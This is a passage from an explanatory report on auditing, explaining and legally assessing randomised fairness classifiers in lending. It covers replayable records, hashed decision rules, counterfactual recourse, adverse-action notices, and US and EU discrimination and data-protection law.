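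*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) builds on the same idea to select records for audits. It traces the idea to election audits, where officials fix the list of ballots before anyone draws the public seed that determines which ones to check.

The order of the steps matters because many frauds happen before or after the draw. Kroll and colleagues discuss the lottery that the US State Department runs for 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Its program took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. In the lottery for fiscal year 2012, programming errors led the department to announce incorrect results. Even if the department had published anonymous entry numbers, officials could have assigned a winning number to a favoured person afterwards. The lender could also cheat by entering a friend several times under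 invented identities, so the auditor should also check that the applicants on the list exist.

Cryptography can reduce how much the lender has to disclose. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a system in which a company commits to its data and model, an auditor requests a calculation, and the company returns the result with a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct. In principle, the lender could prove that its expected gap is below 5 points without showing anyone the components. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data* notes that such proofs require far more computation than its own approach and still need a commitment before the audit.

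Two parties who don't trust each other can also produce a random value together. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a protocol for generating the random noise that protects people's privacy in training data. Its guarantee holds even if one party cheats, except that the cheater can abort the protocol. A lender that used this for loans would have to log every aborted draw, because otherwise it could abandon the ones it disliked and try again.

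### What a replayable record holds

| Item | What it allows the auditor to check |
|---|---|
| The features as the components received them, including any values the software filled in | That the lender judged the right data |
| The version of the components and weights, with its commitment | That the lender used the rule it had announced |
| Each component's answer, and f(x) | Whether the outcome depended on chance |
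| The random number, with the seed, beacon value and identifier behind it | That nobody chose the draw |
| The applicant's earlier applications and draws, including aborted ones | That nobody repeated the draw until it came out right |
| The software versions and numerical settings | That a replay should give the same answer |
| The decision, its time and any manual override | That the applicant received the answer the rule gave |

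A lender using a deterministic classifier could leave out the two rows about draws but would still need the others. Chance therefore adds only a few numbers per applicant to the records, on top of any logs the law requires.

Kroll and colleagues point out that logs are ordinary files, which an insider can rewrite to describe events that never happened. The lender can guard against this by publishing a commitment to each day's log. The commitment to the rule similarly guards against someone replacing the rule after it has been checked. In US elections, officials have sometimes used updated voting software instead of the version that had been certified.

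Even a perfect replay shows only that the lender applied its announced rules consistently, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. A mixture with a 20-point gap can pass this test as easily as one with no gap.

### What changes with a hashed rule

If the lender replaces the random draw with a hash of the applicant's record, as Cotter and colleagues suggest, the same record always gets the same decision. The auditor then needs only one query per person, repeating a matched-pair test gives the same result, and the lender doesn't have to store individual random numbers. To replay a decision, the auditor needs the components, their weights, any rule that sorts records into clusters, and the key, which is the set of random constants in the hash function. The version by Wu and colleagues uses two hash functions, so she needs both keys.

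The hashed rule now decides applicants' outcomes, so an auditor should measure its group rates directly. With 1,000 different records, its gap between groups typically differs from the mixture's expected gap by about a percentage point.

An auditor still has to ask whether the draw was honest, but only about the one occasion when the lender chose the key. A lender that wants to favour five friends, each with an acceptance probability of 1/3, can try keys until one accepts all five. That takes about 3⁵ = 243 attempts on average, which a computer can finish almost instantly. A lender could also search for a key that makes the gap on a known test file look perfect. The remedy is again to combine a committed secret with a later beacon value. The auditor should also pick her test file after the lender has fixed the key.

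The lender should restrict access to the key and show it to the auditor in confidence, because applicants who know it can work out which trivial change to their record turns a no into a yes. An applicant with f(x) = 1/3 who can try ten such changes has about a 98% chance that at least one works. Employees with the key could sell this advice.

Keeping the key secret also requires a suitable hash function. The simple one described earlier reveals the key to anyone who sees two lines of the log. In the example with the prime 101, records 37 and 38 had remainders of 27 and 74. The difference between the remainders is the multiplier, α₁ = 47, and either record then gives the added constant, α₀ = 5. Anyone with these two values could compute the number for every other applicant. The proofs about group rates need only a simple function of this kind, but a lender that wants secrecy should use a cryptographic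 hash with a secret key.

### Are ordinary classifiers easier to replay?

A deterministic classifier gives the same answer for the same features only if the computer does the arithmetic the same way. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested how much this matters. They kept the trained models, records, cut-offs and audit code fixed, and changed only how the computers represented and multiplied numbers. The models predicted income, employment, mortgage approval and readmission to hospital.

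One of their models was a 4-billion-parameter language model that made 204,204 decisions under each setting. The table compares these decisions with those it made under 64-bit arithmetic.

| Numerical setting | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Standard 32-bit arithmetic, on three kinds of processor | 0 |
| Faster, coarser multiplication on one processor | 41 |
| The same setting on another processor | 39 |
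| 16-bit arithmetic | 586 |
| 8-bit arithmetic in a common serving program | 3,654 |

The two processors that used less precise multiplication changed the answers for overlapping but different sets of people, all of whom were close to the cut-off.

Such changes rarely altered the result of an audit. Zhang and Chu passed a model if its gap was at most 0.05. In the tests they had planned, changing only the arithmetic did not alter any verdict. In a later analysis that weighted the survey data, one gap rose from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one processor and 0.0503 on another, which turned a pass into a fail.

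The 8-bit and 16-bit settings, which can also change the model's stored weights or the software that runs it, altered more verdicts. In the clearest case, a larger language model predicted whether people had jobs. With 32-bit arithmetic, it selected 45% of them and had a gap of 0.057 between men and women, so it failed the test. With 8-bit arithmetic, it selected 54%, the gap was 0.042, and it passed. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version failed too, so they don't conclude that it is fairer. Every verdict that changed at the planned cut-offs was also close enough to the limit that a different sample of people could have changed it.

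For a lender, the effect is probably small. Logistic regression and boosted trees, the base learners in the 2018 experiments, never changed a decision when only the arithmetic differed. Even the 8-bit setting changed less than 2% of the small language model's decisions, whereas the random draw determines 20% of the lender's. A mixture has several cut-offs, one for each component, so more applicants may be close to one. But if rounding changes one component's answer, f(x) changes only by that component's weight.

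The study weakens the idea that a deterministic system needs no record beyond the model and the data. Zhang and Chu list what determines the arithmetic, including the precision of each step, the versions of the software libraries and how the program groups records into batches. Their own records did not include all of these. They also warn that a company could look for a setting under which its model passes, much as a dishonest lender could look for a convenient seed. They propose that the auditor choose the settings, groups and tests before anyone scores the records, and report how far each result varies across those settings.

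## Can a refused applicant be told why?

An auditor with good records can replay a refusal step by step, but an applicant needs a short explanation she can understand and act on. A lender that uses a deterministic classifier can explain how that classifier treated her record. A lender that uses a mixture could explain the component classifier it drew, her acceptance probability f(x), or the draw itself.

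Suppose both of the lender's classifiers score applicants by adding up points. The first, h₁, gives one point for each $1,000 of income, subtracts one for each $1,000 of card debt and adds two for each year at the current address. It accepts anyone with at least 38 points. People in group 1 tend to stay longer at one address, and the second classifier, h₂, which the fairness correction produced, ignores time at address. It gives one point for each $1,000 of income, subtracts two for each $1,000 of card debt and accepts anyone with at least 30 points.

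One applicant earns $36,000, owes $6,000 on her credit cards and has lived at the same address for five years. h₁ gives her 36 − 6 + 10 = 40 points and accepts her. h₂ gives her 36 − 12 = 24 points and refuses her. The lender draws h₂, which happens with probability 2/3, and refuses her.

### Three explanations of one refusal

The lender could explain h₂ by telling her that her card debt was too high for her income. This is true of the rule it applied, and it gives her something to work on. But it leaves out that the other classifier would have accepted the same file if it had been drawn. She may conclude that her record fell short of the lender's standard, when it met one of the lender's two standards.

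An explanation of f(x) would describe what made her chance 1/3. Averaging the components' points by their weights, the obvious way to do this, gives a rule that the lender never used to decide anything. Under that rule, each year at an address counts for 2/3 of a point, though h₂ ignored her address altogether. Her chance can also stay the same when her averaged points change. If she pays off $1,000 of card debt, they rise by 5/3, but h₁ still accepts her, h₂ still refuses her, and f(x) stays at 1/3.

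Fairlearn's code never draws a component and instead uses f(x) directly in the decision. But f(x) is a sum of weights, not of points, so averaging the points would still describe a different rule from the one the code applies.

Finally, the lender could explain that two rules gave different decisions on her application, and a random draw selected the one that refused her. Among people with her record, the draw is the only difference between those who got a loan and those who didn't. But she can't learn what to change from this explanation alone.

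About one refusal in seven depends on the draw, because both classifiers refuse 600 of the roughly 700 people the lender turns down each week. The lender has to run both classifiers on every refused application to know which refusals depended on the draw.

### What does a counterfactual promise?

Lenders can also explain a refusal with a counterfactual, a statement of what change to the record would have led to acceptance. Researchers call a change that an applicant can make *recourse*. Both classifiers refuse a second applicant, who earns $30,000, owes $6,000 and has also lived at her address for five years.

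| Card debt she pays off | Points from h₁ (38 needed) | Points from h₂ (30 needed) | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 18 | 0 |
| $4,000 | 38 | 26 | 1/3 |
| $6,000 | 40 | 30 | 1 |

If the lender drew h₁, it could truthfully tell her, "With $4,000 less card debt, we would have accepted you." But if she pays off $4,000 and applies again, the newly drawn classifier will refuse her two times out of three. She would have had to pay off $6,000 to be certain of acceptance. The lender therefore has to say whether following its advice would get her accepted by every classifier in the mixture or only improve her chances.

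A change that leads one component to accept an applicant can lead another to refuse her. Suppose the first applicant moves house for a job that pays $6,000 more. h₂ now gives her 30 points and accepts her, but h₁ gives her only 36 and refuses her, because she has lost her five years at one address. Her acceptance probability rises only to 2/3, even though she has fixed what seemed to be the reason for her refusal.

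*Recourse* becomes definite again if the lender stores each person's random number u and reuses it. An applicant with u = 0.5 needs an acceptance probability of at least 0.5, so satisfying h₂ is enough. An applicant with u = 0.8 has to satisfy both classifiers. Two people with identical records can then get different advice, but each can rely on the advice she gets. Computing u by hashing the record has the opposite effect, because any change to the record produces a new u. The smallest change that leads to acceptance might then be one extra dollar of income, and telling the applicant so would be accurate but useless.

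A lender could also promise to accept anyone who makes the recommended change, without another draw. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) cites earlier arguments that people can trust such advice only if the decision-maker commits to reversing its decision once they have followed it. The paper argues that the advice has to survive plausible uncertainties if it is to work like a contract. The lender creates one such uncertainty by making a new random draw, so it seems reasonable to expect the lender to remove it. But the promise can affect parity. If 20 more people in group 1 than in group 2 take it up, the gap between the groups shifts by 4 points in favour of group 1.

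### Advice that satisfies several models

There seems to be no published method specifically for explaining the decisions of a randomised classifier. The closest research is on predictive multiplicity among similarly accurate models.

*Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2023) studies how to combine disagreeing models so that the result also gives people usable counterfactuals. It shows that natural extensions of existing methods lack some desirable properties. Its alternative uses computational argumentation, a formal way of weighing conflicting claims, and loses little accuracy. But a lender that combined h₁ and h₂ this way would replace the random draw, and the new rule is not guaranteed to keep the mixture's acceptance rates.

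Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for a single change that every model in a set would accept. If x is the applicant's current record, x′ the changed one and δ the most she can afford to spend on changing it, the method tries to

minimise maxᵢ ℓ(hᵢ(x′), 1) subject to cost(x, x′) ≤ δ.

Here hᵢ(x′) is model i's score for the changed record, and the loss ℓ falls as that score rises. The method therefore concentrates on whichever model gives the changed record the lowest score.

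Like the reduction, it plays a two-player game. In each round, one player proposes the change that does best against a weighted average of the models, and the other raises the weights of the models with the highest losses. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then after T rounds with n models the two players' possible gains add up to at most

2√(ln n / T),

plus any error by the solver that finds the changes. With two models, about 1,100 rounds bring this limit down to 0.05.

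In general, the guarantee covers only advice chosen at random from the proposals of all the rounds, so the method for explaining a mixture also produces a mixture. When the losses are convex, as they are for logistic regression with a suitable loss, the lender can average the proposals into one. For decision trees, Jabbari keeps the best single proposal and calculates how far it could be from the optimum.

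A lender could use its mixture's components as the set of models, because the method accepts any finite set. But the method was built for a slightly different problem and ignores the weights, so a component that the lender draws 1% of the time can determine the advice for everyone. And if no change within an applicant's budget satisfies every component, the method may bring her closer to passing the strictest one without getting her past any that she fails now. Maximising f(x′) within her budget would probably serve her better, as long as the lender tells her the resulting probability.

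Sometimes no change satisfies every model, whatever the budget. The reduction can produce a component that refuses everyone in group 1, and if the mixture includes it, nobody in that group can reach an acceptance probability of 1 by changing their income or debts. Less extreme disagreement can also make acceptance by every model harder to achieve. In tests on six data sets, Jabbari found that larger budgets generally helped, but that requiring acceptance by more diverse models could make success much rarer. This is relevant here because a mixture's components are likely to be diverse. The tests covered only people whom at least half the models refused, so they provide no evidence about someone whom only a low-weight component refuses.

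### Credit refusals in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, including the principal ones (section 1002.9, quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*). A lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The reasons it gives for a refusal must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender needn't give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also needn't explain how or why a factor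 counted against them, so "length of residence" is enough.

Under the commentary, a lender may choose the reasons in several ways. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed. Suppose the people who barely pass h₂ earn $38,000 and owe $4,000 on their cards, on average. The first applicant is 4 points below their average on card debt and 2 points below on income, so the lender should list card debt first and income second.

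Now suppose she had only just moved to her address. h₁ would give her 30 points and h₂ would still give her 24, so both would refuse her. If, on average, the people who barely pass h₁ earn $35,000, owe $5,000 and have lived at their address for four years, she scores 8 points lower than they do for residence, 1 lower for debt and 1 higher for income.

| Component drawn | Main reason for the refusal |
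|---|---|
| h₁ | Length of residence |
| h₂ | Card debt |

The draw made no difference to her answer but determined the reason she got. Averaging the two sets of reasons would put length of residence on her notice even when the lender drew h₂. The commentary rules this out for credit scoring, because the reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored. (If the software runs both components on everyone, as Fairlearn's does, a lender could argue that it scored her residence too.)

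Whether the lender must also disclose the draw is a matter of interpretation, because neither the quoted rule nor the commentary mentions chance, and no court or regulator seems to have ruled on it. In favor of disclosure, the lender must give its actual reasons and may not leave out a principal one, and for the first applicant the draw mattered as much as her debt. The commentary also covers lenders that score applications and send those in a "gray band" to a loan officer. If the officer refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. An applicant on whom h₁ and h₂ disagree is in a similar position, with a random draw in place of the officer.

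However, the commentary is about factors that a lender scores or reviews in an applicant's record, which doesn't contain the random number. For combined systems, it also requires the reasons to come from the part that the applicant failed, which here would be h₂. A notice that lists only h₂'s factors therefore probably meets the wording, while one that mentions only the random draw probably doesn't, because it is no more specific than telling her that she missed the qualifying score.

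The CFPB has withdrawn more detailed guidance on algorithms. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular about reasons for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, withdrawn on May 12, 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) also lists a 2023 circular on the proper use of the sample forms for refusals. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency said the withdrawal was not necessarily final but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. NCLC (2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use them in court. The regulation and its official commentary remain in place, so creditors must still give specific reasons.

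### The GDPR and the right to an explanation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Its recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

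The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), explained what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, which didn't explain the refusal.

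The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that an Austrian court might accept a statement of the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

This ruling makes an explanation based on averaged points hard to defend. Equal weighting did not seem to account for the customer's actual result, and a lender that drew h₂ likewise did not apply an average of h₁ and h₂. A counterfactual based on h₂ alone would be accurate but incomplete. The first applicant would learn that $3,000 less card debt would have changed the answer, but not that a different draw could have changed it with the same data.

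The argument for disclosing the role of chance is stronger here than under Regulation B. A random draw between two classifiers is part of the procedure the lender applied. The Court of Justice of the European Union also tied the right to its purpose of letting people contest decisions, and an applicant can't challenge a draw she doesn't know about. The lender could object that the ruling concentrates on how a company uses personal data and asks for a simple explanation, but one sentence about the draw would hardly complicate the explanation. A lender probably has to disclose the draw, at least to applicants on whom the classifiers disagreed. This is an interpretation, because the case before the court involved no random decisions.

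An applicant may also be able to ask for the number u. If the lender stores it under her name, it is probably personal data, and Article 15 gives her access to her personal data as well as to the logic of the decision. If the lender regards the components and weights as trade secrets, the ruling requires it to show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. A national law can't exclude all such information in advance.

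### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken".

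Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, interprets this in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) to mean that the GDPR takes priority whenever its right to an explanation applies. Article 86 would therefore matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing the mixture's output, because the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not cover that case.

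The right has little practical effect yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but an amending law published the month before postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. The text on EUR-Lex does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which for credit scoring now apply from December 2, 2027. While the amendment was still a proposal, the European Commission said in slides included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that Article 86 might formally apply but would have no practical effect until the classification rules applied. The same reasoning seems to fit the final law.

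Some lenders may avoid the duty for longer. Under the amended transitional rules, if a high-risk system is already in use before the classification rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private lender that introduces a mixture in 2027 and keeps its design unchanged could fall outside Article 86. It is unclear whether retraining the components or changing their weights would count as a significant change.

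Where Article 86 does apply, the draw looks like a main element of the decision for any applicant the component classifiers disagreed about. BEUC argues that an explanation should let people recognise possible violations of their rights and decide whether to complain, which would support disclosing the draw. However, BEUC represents consumers, and it asks for official guidelines because the article's wording leaves so much open. There seems to be no ruling on chance under this article either.

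### What could the notice include?

A lender can include the component's reasons, the draw and a reliable counterfactual in a few sentences. The first applicant's notice might read:

> We use two scoring rules and choose between them at random. One would have accepted your application, but we drew the other, which refused it because of your card debt and income. If your card debt had been $3,000 lower, both rules would have accepted it.

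The last sentence is true because h₁ would then give her 43 points and h₂ 30. For the 600 people both classifiers refuse, the lender could leave out the claim that one rule would have accepted them, but it should still take the reasons from the classifier it drew.

If the lender discloses the draw, the applicant also learns that resubmitting the same record might work, which would be easier than paying off $3,000. The lender therefore has another reason to store the draw and to tell her that a new application with the same record will get the same answer. She may also ask why the lender uses two rules. It does so because it wants to accept both groups at the same rate, which raises questions of discrimination law.

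## How do discrimination law and model-governance rules treat these methods?

A lender that uses a mixture can face two separate legal objections. The first is that it used race or sex to train the component classifiers. This objection applies equally to a single classifier from grid search. The second is that it decided some applications by random draw, and this would apply even if it had trained the components without group data. US courts have decided many discrimination cases that bear on the first objection but hardly any that bear on the second.

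### Does training with the protected attribute break the law?

US law prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) applies this rule to lending, the Fair Housing Act to housing and home loans, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act to jobs. A lower cut-off for one racial group is a clear example. The reduction is harder to classify. It uses past applicants' groups to compute training weights, but the finished classifiers can run without the attribute, and two new applicants with the same features then have the same acceptance probability whatever their group. (A lender that includes the attribute among the features, as the 2018 experiments did, loses this defence.)

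In *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (2020), Zach Harned and Hanna Wallach recommend that hiring software use race only in training. They argue that excluding race completely does little good because the software finds proxies for it, while using race at every stage appears to violate Title VII. They compare their approach to audits, in which employers already examine their results by race. Wallach also helped develop the 2018 reduction, so she has an interest in the answer.

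In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman argues that the law does not forbid every use of race within an algorithm, and that using race to decide which other features to rely on need not be disparate treatment. Her argument is strongest when a feature predicts the outcome less well for one group. It less clearly covers h₂, which gives up accuracy to close a gap. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent concludes that the law leaves room for race-aware corrections, partly because the Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary affirmative action by employers. But he wrote before the Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023, so his argument is probably weaker now.

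Thomas Nachbar is more sceptical in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021). He separates the decision to reject an old procedure from the decision to adopt a new one, and argues that different legal requirements apply to each. A lender has some freedom to abandon a model over its unequal results, but it must still choose the replacement lawfully. The reduction combines both decisions in every round, because it measures the groups' results and adjusts the weights to change those results.

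Much of the legal argument depends on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated when it threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial disparity in the results, after candidates had taken the exam and some had earned a promotion. The court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A lender that corrects its classifier before anyone applies can argue that it did only what the court allowed.

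Suppose the applicant with $6,000 of card debt, whom h₁ accepts and h₂ refuses, belongs to group 1. She could argue that she lost her loan because the lender wanted to help group 2. The lender could reply that h₂ would refuse anyone with her record, whatever their group. Both arguments are serious, and there seems to be no court decision on a classifier trained this way.

In the European Union, the lender first has to comply with data protection law. The GDPR allows organisations to process data on race, religion, health and some other sensitive subjects only under listed exceptions. Sex and age are not among these subjects, so correcting a gap between men and women needs no exception. For the sensitive subjects, Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use the data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider has to show that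 other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. It must also limit access to the data and delete it once the bias is corrected.

The reduction suits these conditions better than separate cut-offs, because a lender using separate cut-offs must know every new applicant's group. However, permission to process the data does not make the resulting decisions lawful. EU equality law prohibits direct discrimination and limits positive action, but how it applies to corrections made in training is unsettled.

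### Could the law require a fairer classifier?

A disparate impact claim challenges a practice that looks neutral but hurts one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. A claimant first shows the disparity, and the lender then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The claim can still succeed if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need about as well.

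Lenders often measure the disparity by dividing one group's acceptance rate by the other's. As a rule of thumb, US employment agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. With h₁, the lender accepts 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, a ratio of 0.5. Adding h₂ to the mixture raises the ratio, and errors increase at a steady rate as it rises.

| Weight on h₁ | Group 1 accepted | Group 2 accepted | Ratio | Error rate |
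|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 0.50 | 10% |
| 5/6 | 37.5% | 22.5% | 0.60 | 11% |
| 2/3 | 35% | 25% | 0.71 | 12% |
| 5/9 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 0.80 | 12.7% |
| 1/3 | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 14% |

It is unclear how many extra errors a lender must accept. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders deal with discrimination. A few participants described choosing the fairest model whose performance was within 1–2% of the best. A former regulator said that several companies accepted no loss of performance. With two extra percentage points of error, the lender can reach a ratio of 0.71, which is still below 0.8.

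Using h₂ alone would not help, because it reverses the disparity and has a 16% error rate. A claimant might therefore have to propose the mixture as the less discriminatory alternative. The lender could object that random decisions create problems of their own, such as complaints and decisions that are harder to explain. No court seems to have considered whether a lender must adopt a randomised procedure because it is fairer.

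### What did the CFPB change in 2026?

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amended regulation states that ECOA doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. The change followed a 2025 executive order against such liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the agency had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in its supervision or enforcement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had removed the concept from its fair-lending handbook in 2025, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

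The CFPB mainly argued that disparate impact conflicts with the words of the statute. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the regulation had included the test since 1977, and that Congress amended the Act several times without removing it. NCLC is an advocacy group and represents plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits against the rule.

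The new official commentary also affects the first objection, about training. It says that neutral criteria still violate the Act if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The reduction makes a classifier more lenient towards features common in group 2 to raise that group's acceptance rate. A critic could call this a proxy designed to give group 2 an advantage. The lender could answer that it meant to remove an advantage group 1 got from counting time at an address. The quoted wording provides no test for distinguishing these two intentions.

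A lender that corrected a gap before July 2026 could say it was trying to comply with the regulation. Under the CFPB's current reading of ECOA, a lender has less reason to correct the gap and more reason to worry about how it does so. For-profit lenders also can't easily use special purpose credit programmes, which ECOA allows for disadvantaged groups, because the new rule stops them from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility.

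Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. The plaintiffs listed in NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) include SolasAI, which sells software for finding less discriminatory models. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule is in force while the case continues, according to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027. According to the blog, the losing side is likely to appeal, and the Supreme Court may well decide that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed the second lawsuit on October 29, as Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

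The rule changes the regulation but not the statute. Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently read ECOA to prohibit disparate impact, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Mortgage lenders can also still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows them. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but it can't repeal the Act.

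State law may also apply. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association argues in its suit that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

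A lender with a 20-point gap could therefore face a disparate-impact claim over its mortgages anywhere in the country. Whether it could face one over its car loans depends on the state and on whether courts accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

### Which methods do lenders actually use?

Black and colleagues conducted their interviews before the rule changed. They found that lenders covered by fair-lending law had specialised teams and formal testing procedures, but used very different methods. The main worry about methods was that using race or sex to build a model might count as disparate treatment, even if the aim was to reduce discrimination.

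| How a lender uses the protected attribute | Example | What participants described |
|---|---|---|
| To test a finished model | Comparing acceptance rates | Standard practice for high-risk models |
| To choose among finished models | Training many candidates and picking a fair one | Some lenders, with their lawyers' approval |
| To train a model | Adversarial networks, which penalise a model if another network can detect the group | One engineer reported using them, but many firms avoid such methods |
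| To decide about an applicant | Separate cut-offs | Firms screen out the attribute and obvious proxies |

The reduction belongs in the third row. Grid search also belongs there because it uses group-based weights to produce its candidates, although it looks like a second-row method.

The most common correction was "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one feature at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity shrinks without much loss of performance. Several participants said this no longer works for complex models. In the simple points example, though, a lender that dropped time at address from h₁ might get something close to h₂. Few lawyers would object to that, but they might object if the reduction produced the same rule, because it uses applicants' group membership to find it.

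Many lenders also stop the people who build models from seeing demographic data. A separate team tests the model and may tell them only that it has to change. One engineer described going back and forth with that team without being allowed to see its analysis. At another firm, modellers could use an automatic tool to estimate bias, but only a limited number of times. A lawyer there worried that someone could run it 150 times and infer the demographic information.

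The reduction does much the same thing automatically, for up to 50 rounds by default in Fairlearn. Its weights can also reveal each person's group. In the earlier worked round, applicants who repaid had a weight of 0.8 in group 1 and 1.2 in group 2. Anyone who saw the weights next to the outcomes could sort the whole file by group. A lender that wants to keep this separation would have to let the testing team run the training loop.

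Outside mortgage lending, most lenders have no record of applicants' race. They estimate it from surnames and addresses with a method the CFPB described in 2014. If a lender trained a mixture on these estimates, the fairness guarantees would apply to the estimated groups, which may differ from applicants' actual groups.

Black and colleagues cite the 2018 reduction in their introduction, but their participants describe neither it nor randomised classifiers. This is consistent with the lack of any public account of a lender using a mixture. The study could have missed lenders that do, because the sample left out small institutions and participants had reasons to be discreet. Black and colleagues disagree with the view that such methods are too risky, following the legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) examines the question in detail.

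Lenders kept testing mainly because they expected regulators to examine them regularly, and less because they feared lawsuits. One lender's lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." Now that federal agencies have stopped looking for disparate impact, some lenders will probably test less, and demand for better corrections may shrink as a result.

### Who answers for a refusal that a draw produced?

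The lender is responsible for credit decisions made by a random draw from the mixture. ECOA regulates creditors' decisions and makes no exception for those reached by chance. The lender chose the components, their weights and the method of drawing, so it can't treat an unlucky draw as an outside event. Buying the mixture from a vendor probably wouldn't change this, since the lender still makes the credit decision.

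Choosing a component at random also doesn't make an unlawful one lawful. The reduction can produce a classifier that refuses everyone in group 1 if the protected attribute is among its features. Someone refused by that classifier was denied a loan because of her group, and pointing out that another component might have treated her differently is unlikely to help the lender. Before using a mixture, a lender should ask whether it could defend each component alone.

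That test may be too strict for disparate impact, since a mixture can have no gap even when one of its components has a large one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not defend an exam that screened out Black candidates by citing a balanced final result. A group 2 applicant refused by h₁ might compare h₁ to that exam. But every candidate in *Teal* had to pass the exam, whereas no applicant has to pass h₁ if the lender draws a new component for each person. The comparison is stronger if the lender draws once a week, because everyone who applies that week faces the same component. No court seems to have applied *Teal* to a mixture.

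### Can a claimant prove that someone comparable was treated better?

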